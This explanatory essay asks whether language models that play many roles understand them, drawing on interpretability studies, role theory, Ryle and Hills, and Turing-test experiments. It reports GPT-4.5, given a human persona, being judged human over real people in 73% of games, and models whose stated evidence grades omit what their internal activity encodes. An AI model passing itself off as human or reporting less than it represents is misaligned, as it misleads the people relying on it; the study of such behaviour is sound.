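# Whether an AI system that can play many social roles understands them

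## How a language model comes to act in many roles

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then use to generate text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A user can ask one of these systems to respond as a doctor, a poet, a computer terminal or a group of voters, and it will usually produce something acceptable. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this versatility is evidence that a system understands the roles it takes. The disagreement matters in practice because people act on the output of these systems.

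### One question under three role instructions

In a hypothetical example, a language model receives the same message in three separate conversations. A parent writes that her seven-week-old son has a temperature of 38.3°C and asks what to do. Each conversation opens with a role instruction, a line of text that tells the model whom or what to act as. The first tells it to act as a family doctor, the second as a pharmacist, and the third as a grandmother who raised five children.

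In the doctor's role, the model writes that a fever at seven weeks needs medical attention now, tells the parent to ring 111, the urgent advice line of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and asks how the baby is feeding and breathing. In the pharmacist's role, it first tells the parent not to give paracetamol or ibuprofen at that age, then says to ring 111. In the grandmother's role, it is warm and rambles a little, with a story about a bad night with a second daughter, and it tells the parent to ring 111 before doing anything else.

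The three differ considerably in vocabulary, length, order of points, and the life the speaker claims to have led, including a second daughter the model does not have. The advice to call stays the same, as it should, because the danger depends on the child's age and temperature, not on who is speaking. The NHS's *fever in children* page tells parents to call 111 for a child under three months with a temperature of 38°C or higher, and it rules out paracetamol under two months and ibuprofen under three months. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, places these infants in a high-risk group.

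The grandmother could stay in character and still give advice that is bad for the child. She might say to sponge the boy down with cool water and see how he is in the morning. A stereotypical grandmother could well say that, but the NHS page advises against sponging.

The model may answer successfully because it understands what a doctor or a pharmacist is for, what each owes the parent and where each role's competence stops. Or it may only match the vocabulary, tone and structure that people expect of a role, without any of the abilities needed to understand it.

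The steadiness of the advice is only weak evidence of comprehension. The rule about three months and 38°C is standard health advice, and a model that had merely stored the sentence could restate it in any voice. A correct answer would be harder to explain as recall if the parent never gave the baby's age and mentioned only that they had come home from the maternity ward last month. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lost accuracy when the facts of a case came in the patient's own voice, which is a reason to care about such rewording. The experimenters took the problem seriously enough to write an instruction telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke and attend only to the clinical facts.

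The parent gets the same advice tonight whether the model understands the doctor's role or has learned only its form. The difference matters for her next question, which may be unusual. The boy may have been wrapped in two blankets when she took his temperature, or had a vaccination the day before. If the model understands the role, she has some reason to trust it on a case that no leaflet covers, but if it has only the form, it will sound equally confident whether or not it is right. Fluent clinical talk from a human doctor is some evidence of training, since few people acquire one without the other. The same inference does not hold for a model that learned the talk from text.

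The parent also cannot learn how strong the medical evidence is by asking the model. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) examined 22 models and found, in the internal activity of every one, a signal of how strongly the evidence supported a medical claim. The grades that the models stated when asked, which are all the parent would see, carried no information about that strength.

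### From next-word prediction to a default assistant

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the basic task as predicting which words are likely to follow a given passage, if the passage comes from the same source as the mass of public text on the internet. The network computes $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. During training, developers show the network real text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour, so that it assigns more probability to the token that did come next.

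People wrote most of that text in a particular role, such as a nurse handing over a ward, a litigant, or a teenager on a forum. The writer's role is therefore a strong clue to what comes next. After "I'd like you to take", a doctor's letter probably continues with a dose, and a drawing teacher's notes with a pencil. A network that assigns "pencil" the same probability in both texts makes larger errors than one that adjusts its predictions to who is writing.

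Researchers can measure how much of a writer's style this process picks up. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate model on each author's works, then checked which model best predicted a new text. It was always the true author's model. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", still captured patterns particular to an author, as did models trained only on content words. Models trained only on the sequence of parts of speech could not distinguish most of the authors. The test measures adaptability of form almost entirely, since the results do not depend on whether a model can follow the plot.

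Learning to predict text can lead a model to infer an author's beliefs as well as their style. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with a made-up encyclopedia that has three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's internal activity. From the network's state at the fifth token of an article it had never seen, the probe identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of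 the time. Training produced this inference because inferring the author's type helped the network predict the rest of the article.

The experiment only partly supports the view that the network understands the roles it plays. Given an O-type article, the network predicts well by continuing with contradictions, because that is what O-type authors write. Next-word prediction rewards matching the author, so it rewards accuracy about the world only where the author was accurate.

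A model can sometimes change what a character believes while keeping the facts the same. Andreas gives a sample from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, about a character named Pat who watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt makes Pat a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When it makes Pat someone who has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the text adds that this is incorrect. But the same model also produced a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died and whose mother always made it for her as a child. Newer models rarely make such obvious mistakes.

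A network at this stage, which developers call a base model, has no fixed role. Given the parent's message about the fever, it might well continue with a post from a second worried parent. Engineers can already get it to act as an assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having it write the assistant's part. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early prompt of this kind that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully.

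Post-training makes this arrangement the default. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters again, so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and harmful or mistaken ones less so. They may also choose a temperament. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reprints an interview in which Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes writing out traits the model should have, then having the model generate questions relevant to each trait and responses to them. Post-training produces the default assistant, the character that answers when nobody has asked for a different one. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines this character from the many the network had already learned to simulate, a view they call the persona selection model.

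A role instruction adds text before the conversation, so the network computes the probability of each token given the instruction as well as the question. It doesn't change the parameters, so the next conversation starts from the default assistant again. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) gives a typical example, an instruction to be a British nobleman and answer elegantly. It describes such instructions as superficially effective but unreliable, because the model tends to fall out of character when the conversation runs long, the scene changes or the character has to make a decision.

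Instructions to play a role displace the default assistant more for some roles than for others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to play 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. They used five wordings of each instruction and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another model then classified each answer by whether it fully assumed the role, showed some of the role's attributes while still identifying as an AI, or did not take on the role. Roles close to the default assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, typically produced the mixed result. For example, a model playing a lawyer offered legal help but also stated that it was a language model. The doctor in the fever example would probably produce the same result, whereas the grandmother role requires a bigger departure from the default assistant.

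### What the training method leaves open

A language model's training objective defines success as predicting words correctly, but it "tells us little about *how*" the model performs the task, according to Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They therefore reject the familiar argument that a network trained only to predict words has learned only which words tend to follow which, a position they call the deflationary view.

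To predict the doctor's next sentence to the parent, a network could store an association between "seven weeks", "38" and "call 111". It could also represent the boy as a very young infant, connect his age with the risk of serious infection, and work out what a doctor would advise. On ordinary questions both methods produce the same words and the same prediction error, so training does little to favour either.

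In unusual cases, training does push a model towards the deeper route, because no stock of phrases covers everything that doctors write about. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs a method for multiplying to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly. Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, in which a network appears for a long time only to memorise its examples, then abruptly starts solving ones it has never seen, typically while its internal workings become simpler. A network trained to predict the next word can also learn things that don't help predict that word. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes three ways in which an internal feature can develop, only one of which depends on the feature being directly useful for predicting the immediate next token.

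Researchers who look inside models find shallow and deep mechanisms side by side. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, handled a patient with fever, weight loss and thrush. One pathway linked the symptoms directly to HIV, the correct diagnosis. Another went from fever to flu to pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis. This second pathway looks like reasoning but is medically wrong, because a different bacterium causes tuberculosis, yet the model gave it more weight. After further training on medical data, the model reached HIV through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency. This is a case study of a model that scored only about 51% on a diagnosis benchmark before the extra training, but it suggests that the shallow mechanism is not always the one that errs.

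Anthropic's researchers got a cleaner result from a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a test described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they gave it the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked which one further symptom to check, the model named visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the question, yet internal features that represent it were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. The model's original answer therefore depended partly on a diagnosis that was not in the question. The researchers had picked a textbook case, and they caution that it is only one example.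 In other cases they saw the model apply many rules of thumb in parallel, some clinically sounder than others.

Polished explanations are a poor substitute for this kind of inspection. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses of hospital patients and on their written justifications for those diagnoses. Across 3,033 pairings of case and model, the two scores never differed by three points or more, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching. That conclusion seems too strong, because doctors write justifications as well as diagnoses, and a system that is good at predicting their diagnoses could be good at predicting their justifications for the same reason.

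Understanding a role, in the sense used here, depends on what a system can do with the role, which can be tested without settling whether the system is conscious. Understanding is also different from usefulness. A phrasebook helps a traveller without understanding anything, and a model that did understand the doctor's role might still be too slow or too expensive for a clinic to use.

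## What a social role is and what it takes to understand one

Social scientists borrowed the word "role" from the theatre. The encyclopedia article *Role Theory* credits three writers with independently comparing social life to the stage in the early 1930s. It reports that groups of authors then disagreed over terms, and that some seemed unaware of other versions of the theory. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to choose a definition. In this report, a social role is a position among people that carries tasks, duties, permissions and expectations.

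### Positions and what they demand

The anthropologist Ralph Linton separated a position from the conduct of the person who holds it. In *The Study of Man* (1936), he called the position a status, meaning a collection of rights and duties. The role was its dynamic aspect, which a person performs by putting those rights and duties into effect. Davis (1942), in *A Conceptual Analysis of Stratification*, followed Linton but defined a role as the manner in which someone actually carries out the requirements of a position. This makes it hard to ask whether someone understands a role, because if a pharmacist's role is whatever she does at the counter, she can't get it wrong. If the definition of the role includes the requirements, she or a machine can fail to meet them.

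Some of a role's requirements are moral. In "Role Obligations" (1994), Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role itself gives the requirement its force. On this account, a pharmacist has to check prescriptions because catching errors is part of a pharmacist's function. Simmons (2012), in "External Justifications and Institutional Roles", attacks Hardimon's theory and defends a version of the standard voluntarist view, on which people have these obligations because they agreed to take on the role. The disagreement matters most for roles that nobody chooses, such as daughter. On both views, a pharmacist owes the check to someone, and a person who could list her tasks without seeing that would not fully understand her role.

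The philosopher George Herbert Mead explained how people come to see what they owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* describes his best-known book, *Mind Self and Society*, as a posthumous compilation of student notes and unpublished manuscripts. In it Mead contrasts play with games. A small child plays at being a parent and then a teacher, and the role it plays at one moment does not determine the next. A baseball player has to take on the attitudes of everyone else on the team, meaning their readiness to respond in certain ways. Those attitudes govern the player's next move because they all serve one end. Mead called the organised attitudes of a whole group the "generalized other".

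Mead illustrates this with property. A dog will fight any other dog that tries to take its bone, but a man who says "This is my property" is appealing to an attitude he shares with everybody else in the group, including the person he is warning off, which a dog cannot do. Roles work in the same way, since nobody can grasp what a seller is without some idea of what a buyer expects. Mead regretted his own phrase "taking the rôle of the other" because it suggests an actor, whose attitude he thought more sophisticated than the everyday process he had in mind. An AI system that answers as a doctor, then a poet, then a judge looks from outside like the child at play, and for Mead a simple succession of roles belongs to the earlier and less organised stage.

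The sociologist Erving Goffman took the theatrical comparison further. According to the notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 319*, he examined how people perform their roles and how they distance themselves from them. A surgeon who jokes through a long operation shows her colleagues that she is more than a surgeon, while still operating properly. Someone who never departs from the stereotype of a role may well understand it less than she does.

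These accounts help to distinguish a role from several things that usually accompany it. A job title is a label for a role, and sometimes a poor one, since two people called "manager" may share almost no duties. Some roles, such as patient or neighbour, are not jobs at all. A person can also keep a role's style of speech without fulfilling the role. The grandmother who recommends sponging a feverish baby sounds like a grandmother, but her advice fails the child. Personality belongs to the person in the role, so a brusque pharmacist and a chatty one owe their customers the same checks. A fictional character has a biography and, unlike a role, cannot pass to a successor, so another detective who took over Sherlock Holmes's cases would not become Holmes.

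Role instructions mix all of these. The roles that Lu and colleagues gave their models included the social role of lawyer, but also hive, which isn't a social role. The instruction to be a British nobleman mostly sets a style.

### Understanding as something a person can do

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first considering true propositions and then following them. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and can't tell how to follow it. Another maxim about when to use the maxims wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something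 can't be reduced to knowing that certain things are true.

Philosophers still argue about this regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives one reconstruction, which depends on the premise that a person must contemplate a proposition to use her knowledge of it. Ryle's opponents can reject that premise and say that a skilled player's knowledge guides her moves without her contemplating it. Even if they are right about what skill consists of, the stupid player remains a problem for anyone who treats recitation as evidence of skill.

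Ryle made a similar point about plain facts. A man may have learned a list of road distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley. If someone tells him how far Nettlebed, which lies between the two, is from Henley, and he can't say how far it is from Oxford, he has what Ryle called the museum-possession of his knowledge but not the workshop-possession.

More recent philosophers describe understanding in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts it with knowledge. A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, and know almost nothing else about rain, whereas understanding is about how things connect. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

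Alison Hills applies this idea to reasons. A person might accept, on someone's word, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a vague sense of how that duty supports giving to charity. Hills thinks this person lacks cognitive control over the connection, and in "Understanding Why" (2016) she lists the abilities that make up such control. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer the conclusion from the reason and the reason from the conclusion, and can do both in a similar but different case. For example, a person who understands why a surgeon should not operate on her own child can work out, without help, what is wrong with a judge trying her own brother. The list suits the duties of a role particularly well because most recent work assumes that moral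 understanding is a kind of understanding why, as Dishaw (2024) observes in *The Object of Moral Understanding*.

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa deny that such abilities are special to understanding. Sullivan argues that people need Hills's abilities even to know ordinary propositions, a claim Morita (2024) examines. In Sullivan's example, to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to get the colour right if it changes. If Sullivan is right, the chess player who can only recite lacks knowledge as well as understanding. His opponent would still have abilities that he lacks, so a test of understanding can check for them even while philosophers disagree about whether knowledge also requires them.

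Understanding comes in degrees. The philosopher Bradford Skow argues that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was in acid and still not understand why, since she has no idea how acid turns it red. Others reply that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding, including a cook's understanding that her eyes water because she is chopping onions. A third group says the cook has some understanding, though perhaps not a lot, which seems the sensible answer. People can also understand one part of something and not another, particularly when it is as broad as a role. A new magistrate may see clearly what magistrates are for but have no idea how to keep order in a hearing.

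People are bad at judging where they fall on this scale. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often believe they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A person's claim to understand a role is therefore poor evidence that she does, and there is no obvious reason to give the same claim more weight when it comes from a language model.

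### Five abilities

None of these accounts includes a test for understanding a role. The list below is a test drawn from them, and a different selection would be defensible.

1. **Grasping the role's purpose.** This comes from Hardimon's claim that a role's function fixes its duties. A person who has it can tell what would go wrong, and for whom, if nobody held the position.
2. **Performing its tasks.** Linton's role is rights and duties put into effect, and Ryle's skilled person shows her knowledge in what she does.
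3. **Applying its duties and exceptions to new cases.** Hills requires this of anyone who understands a reason, and Ryle's chess player can't do it.
4. **Seeing the other parties' positions.** Mead's baseball player knows what the others are ready to do and acts on it.
5. **Knowing when to refuse, hand over or step out of the role.** Goffman's role distance is a mild form of this. Stephanie Collins describes a harder case in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, that of a financial adviser who can pass her probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments.

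The second ability need not include the physical parts of a role. Philosophers disagree about whether a ski instructor knows how to do a stunt that her own body can't manage, but a surgeon whose hands have begun to shake still understands surgery. Likewise, a language model shouldn't be marked down because it can't count tablets into a bottle. It should be judged on the parts of a job that consist of reading, calculating, asking and deciding, which are most of what matters in a pharmacist's work.

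The abilities also depend on one another. For example, someone who doesn't know what a rule is for can't tell a real exception from an excuse.

### A prescription for ten times the usual dose

Suppose a man hands a pharmacist a prescription for morphine tablets, 100 mg every four hours. A common starting dose for an adult is 10 mg, so the most likely explanation is that somebody typed an extra zero.

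A pharmacist stops when a prescription looks wrong because part of her job is to catch prescribers' errors before they reach patients. A fluent imitator would also stop and explain that patient safety comes first, but anyone who had read enough of what pharmacists write could give that explanation. A more informative test would be to add that the prescriber is an eminent consultant who dislikes being questioned, and see whether the imitator still makes the check. If the purpose of the check is to catch errors, the consultant's eminence is no reason to skip it.

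She next has to check the man's records, ring the prescriber, ask what dose he intended and write down the answer. The imitator can recite these steps in the right order, but it has a harder time when the error is less visible. Morphine also comes as a liquid, commonly with 10 mg in every 5 ml, so a prescription for 50 ml contains the same 100 mg. The reader has to do the multiplication to see that this is ten times the usual dose.

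The records may then show that the man has cancer, that he has taken morphine for a year, and that his last dose was 90 mg. For him 100 mg is an ordinary next step, and a refusal could leave him in severe pain and in withdrawal. An imitator that has learned to raise the alarm at a tenfold dose will raise it here too. It is just as useful to change the case the other way, so that the prescription is for the usual 10 mg but the patient is frail, has failing kidneys and has never taken an opioid. The usual dose then needs to be queried.

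The man may think the pharmacist suspects him of being an addict. The prescriber is busy and may know something about the case that isn't in her records. She therefore asks the prescriber an open question about the dose he intended, because a tired prescriber might just say yes to "You did mean 100, didn't you?" She also tells the man how he will get through the night if the call takes an hour. An imitator can easily offer sympathy, which sounds the same whatever the other person's situation is. It is less likely to choose the open question, or to notice that the man and the prescriber need to hear different things.

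If she can't reach the prescriber, or if he confirms the dose without giving a reason, she declines to supply it. Unless she has authority to prescribe, she doesn't quietly change the dose to 10 mg either. She sends the man to a doctor who is on duty. If he collapses at the counter, she sets the prescription aside and calls an ambulance. Refusal is probably the easiest of these responses to imitate, because it is the right answer in the textbook version of the story, so a single refusal is weak evidence of understanding. Refusing the man who has never taken morphine but supplying the man with cancer, on identically worded prescriptions, is much stronger evidence.

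### An actor, a student, a nurse and an impostor

A method actor spends six months among surgeons to prepare for a film. By the end he handles the instruments convincingly, talks like a registrar, and may understand what it is like to lose a patient better than most patients do. That gives him some of the fourth ability and probably the first. But he cannot do a surgeon's work, and he would not know what to do if a real patient's bleeding would not stop, because he has prepared for scripted scenes. The only role he understands thoroughly is the actor's, as he shows when a colleague on set really faints and he immediately stops playing the surgeon.

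The medical student who passes every written examination looks like Ryle's chess player, though the comparison is a little unfair to her. She might pass a bad examination by recitation, but a good one includes cases she has never met, and she has to draw the inferences on Hills's list to answer them. She therefore has a fair amount of the third ability, at least when the examiner has already picked out the relevant facts. On a ward she has to find those facts herself, perhaps from a patient who mentions the important one only as he is leaving. Her results are weak evidence of how well she would perform the tasks or whether she would call for help in time.

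A skilled nurse sees a patient whose readings are all normal and says she wants a doctor now. When a colleague asks why, she can only say that he doesn't look right. Some philosophers would deny that she understands what she is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Linda Zagzebski the view that understanding goes with an ability to articulate reasons, since it sounds wrong to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain it. The nurse also fails one item on Hills's list, because she can't explain her judgment in her own words. But Stephen Grimm holds that understanding can be inarticulate, and Ryle wrote that experts in a discipline "can only show what they know".

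The five abilities leave out explanation so that people like the nurse can meet the standard. The drawbacks are that her colleagues can't check her reasons before acting on them, and that we might mistake habit for skill. Ryle distinguished drill, which produces a circus seal's tricks, from training, which enables a person to judge and correct her own performance. If the nurse's alarm responded only to pale skin, and she never noticed that she was missing the same deterioration in darker-skinned patients, drill would be the better description.

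The impostor has a forged diploma and practises medicine competently for years. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters how someone arrives at an insight. Jonathan Kvanvig allows that a reader could come to understand a piece of history from a book full of errors if his dyslexia happened to turn every error into a truth. Duncan Pritchard objects that understanding can't rest on that kind of luck. The impostor's case doesn't depend on who is right, because he learned from sound textbooks and from watching good doctors, and the forgery doesn't change what he can do with a patient. He has the first four abilities, which suggests that a person can understand most of a role without any right to hold it.

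The impostor has trouble with the fifth. He may know that he should not be there, in which case he understands the limit and breaks it. Ryle admitted to lighting his pipe while agreeing with himself that he should smoke less, but he would hesitate to give the impostor full credit, because he thought people show that they know how to behave by behaving correctly. The impostor also has a reason to keep difficult cases that a genuine doctor would have reason to refer, since each referral to a specialist invites someone to look at his work. Seeing him handle routine cases competently would never reveal this.

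### Whether anyone can understand a role from outside

The impostor at least treats patients, but philosophers of social science have long debated the harder question of whether people can understand a role they have never occupied in any form.

The best argument that someone must occupy a role to understand it concerns the mastery of concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The daughter can use the word, but she lacks the experiences that go with it, so she will apply it unreliably. The phrase "responsible for the ward tonight" could be similarly hard to apply for someone who has never had that responsibility. The ethnographer James Spradley made a related claim about method, that immersion in a culture brings out themes a researcher cannot discover any other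 way. Ryle gives a reason to expect this when he argues that people learn methods through exercises that someone else corrects, and that learning facts cannot replace those exercises.

On the other side, positivist critics pointed out that living through events does not enable a person to explain them. Plenty of people hold a role for thirty years without seeing what it is for. Critical theorists add that the forces that shape a role, such as money and power, often operate without the role holder noticing, so an outsider may see them better. Ordinary practice also counts against the requirement that a person hold a role in order to understand it. Examiners license pharmacists who have never been responsible for a pharmacy, and they could hardly do so if no one could understand the role before holding it. Charles Taylor and Thomas McCarthy take a middle position, that an outsider need not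 join in but must begin from the participants' own idea of what they are doing.

The case against a strict requirement seems stronger, partly because experimenters can test Turner's argument. If people without experience of a role apply its concepts unreliably, they should make errors in new cases, and a test of the third and fourth abilities would find those errors. If an outsider made no more errors than practitioners, it would be hard to deny that she understood the role. She would still not know what it is like to hold the role, which Thomas Nagel's followers count as a further set of facts, but none of the five abilities requires that knowledge. It remains unclear how much someone who does not practise in a field can understand through fluency in its language, which the sociologist Harry Collins calls interactional expertise. It is also unclear whether a system that nobody can hold to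 account can grasp a duty at all.

Human outsiders are also an imperfect guide to language models. A historian who has never been a judge has still broken promises, taken blame and waited for others to make decisions about her, and she draws on these experiences when she tries to understand a judge. A language model has an enormous written record of such experiences, but at most one role of its own, that of the assistant, to compare them with.

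## The argument from versatility to understanding

People who credit a language model with understanding its roles often point to how many it can play. Any one role might be a trick, but it seems unlikely that a system has separate tricks for being a pharmacist, a poet, a judge and a grandmother. The argument goes:

1. The system behaves acceptably in many unlike roles.
2. The best explanation of such breadth is that it understands the roles.
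3. So it probably understands them.

This argument is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's diagnosis of measles from a rash and a fever. Its conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, because the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a poor one. The conclusion also covers every role the system plays, but the system may succeed in different roles for different reasons. It might succeed as a pharmacist because it understands pharmacy, and as a judge because it has absorbed many judgments, in which case it understands only the pharmacist's role.

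The link between breadth and reason goes back at least to René Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* (1637). In Part V, Descartes proposes two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a real person. One is speech. A machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touches it, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other is range of action. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but they would fail at others, and the failures would show that they did not act from knowledge. Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. He thought that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

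Descartes inferred a lack of reason from a lack of breadth. The versatility argument infers understanding from breadth, which requires his assumption that anything without reason must have a separate device for each thing it does. That was a fair description of machines in 1637, but a language model uses one network for every role, with no part built specifically for playing a pharmacist. It comes much closer to passing Descartes's tests than he thought any machine could, but he never considered that something other than reason, such as a network that can continue any kind of text, might be a general-purpose instrument.

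### Who decides what is acceptable

On an episode of the American television show *To Tell the Truth*, three men, two of them impostors, each claimed to be Don Hutchison, a professional sponge diver from Florida. A panellist asked one impostor to name the most dangerous enemy he met on a dive, and he said carelessness. When the panellist pressed him to name a living thing, he offered sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really". Three of the four panellists voted for him. The philosopher Susan Sterrett, who tells this story in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020), points out that he had to know which answers the panellists would accept, whether or not they were right, because the panellists were not experts on sponge diving either.

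Like the panel, someone who asks a language model to act as a pharmacist usually cannot judge the answer, since a person who could judge it might not need to ask.

Programs far simpler than a language model have passed this kind of inspection. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, which played a psychiatrist. According to Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the program was about two hundred lines long. It searched the user's sentence for key words and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody". If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. When it found no key word, it could return to something she had said earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA therefore played a role acceptably, at least to an unsuspecting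 user, though nothing inside it could understand that role. Block adds that it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In friendly conversation, an ordinary user notices nothing odd or isn't interested in looking. In aggressive probing, an expert who knows which features of intelligence a system may lack tests for them. Rapaport thinks that whether people take a model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That may be right about how society will come to treat these systems, but the parent with the feverish baby needs to know whether the answer to her unusual question is any good.

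The first premise is clearly true of current language models by the lenient standard. The stricter standard requires someone who knows each role to test the system in it, and passing in one role doesn't show that the system would pass in another.

### Turing's game of impersonation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that some writers find an early version of the mathematician Alan Turing's test in Descartes. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which of them is the woman. She tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead. If asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks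 whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

The original imitation game in Turing's 1950 paper tests role-taking behaviour, since the man and the machine both have to answer as something they are not. Later in the paper, Turing describes a machine playing against a man, and by "man" he may have meant any human being. Most readers think the interrogator in this version has to pick out the human, and this is now known as the Turing test. Turing treated the two versions as equivalent, but Sterrett argues that they are not and that the original is the better test.

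In the familiar version, only the machine has to impersonate anyone, while the human answers as usual. In the original, the man and the machine each try to pass as a woman in separate rounds, and the tester compares how often they succeed. A machine can therefore do better than a man, for example by fooling the interrogator in 3% of rounds against his 1%. A sharp interrogator makes the task harder for both, so the comparison depends less on who is asking. Sterrett also thinks the original demands more thought, because much of ordinary conversation is habitual and a suitable reply may take no effort. A man pretending to be a woman has to notice when his habitual answer would expose him, suppress it, and make up a better one.

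A language model probably does not face the same demand. The man finds the game hard because he has spent his life answering as a man, and a base model has no such habit to overcome. The default assistant is a better parallel, since it has to drop its usual manner to pass as a stranger making small talk. Sterrett says the test does not depend on gender and could use some other ingrained feature of a player's responses.

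Turing also compared a version of his game without the second player to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner can tell the difference only by asking for something the candidate hasn't rehearsed.

### The three-party experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the familiar three-party version of the Turing test. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the person half the time. According to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*, the experiment appeared in *PNAS* in May 2026 and covered 1,023 games, with undergraduates and paid online volunteers as players. The machines, all old by now, were ELIZA, OpenAI's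 GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a particular human character, interrogators chose it over the actual person as the human in 73% of its games. Without that instruction its rate was 36%, and Llama's was 38%, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports. ELIZA scored 23% and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4o can write working software and summarise a contract, and ELIZA can do neither, yet GPT-4o did no better, so the score has little to do with how much a system can do.

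In earlier, simpler tests, a player talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), players judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, and they recognised real people more often than either. *Who are you?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which GPT-4 was judged human 49.7% of the time with its best instruction. Human participants were judged human 66% of the time, so players mistook about a third of them for machines. The paper also describes an online game of two-minute chats with more than 1.5 million players, who identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a machine.

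Jones and Bergen then repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute conversations and included GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. Particle News gives its rate as 59.3% and describes this as only marginally above chance. The fall from 73% could come from the extra time or the change of model, and these two figures are not enough to tell which. Even with three times as long, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person slightly more often than not.

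PsyPost quotes Bergen as suggesting, based on the effect of the instruction, that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take. On this reading, the experimenters worked out what a convincing stranger would be like, and GPT-4.5 carried out their plan. Seeing the other party's position here means anticipating what a suspicious interrogator will look for, and the instruction supplied a good part of that anticipation.

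One could reply that actors need directors too. The instruction left the model's parameters unchanged, so everything it needed to reach 73% was already there. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system does when prompted in a certain way, from a capacity, which is what it could do if its internal state were right. An intelligent person who has decided to act stupid keeps the capacity to respond sensibly. The 36% figure may likewise reflect the default assistant's habits more than what GPT-4.5 could do.

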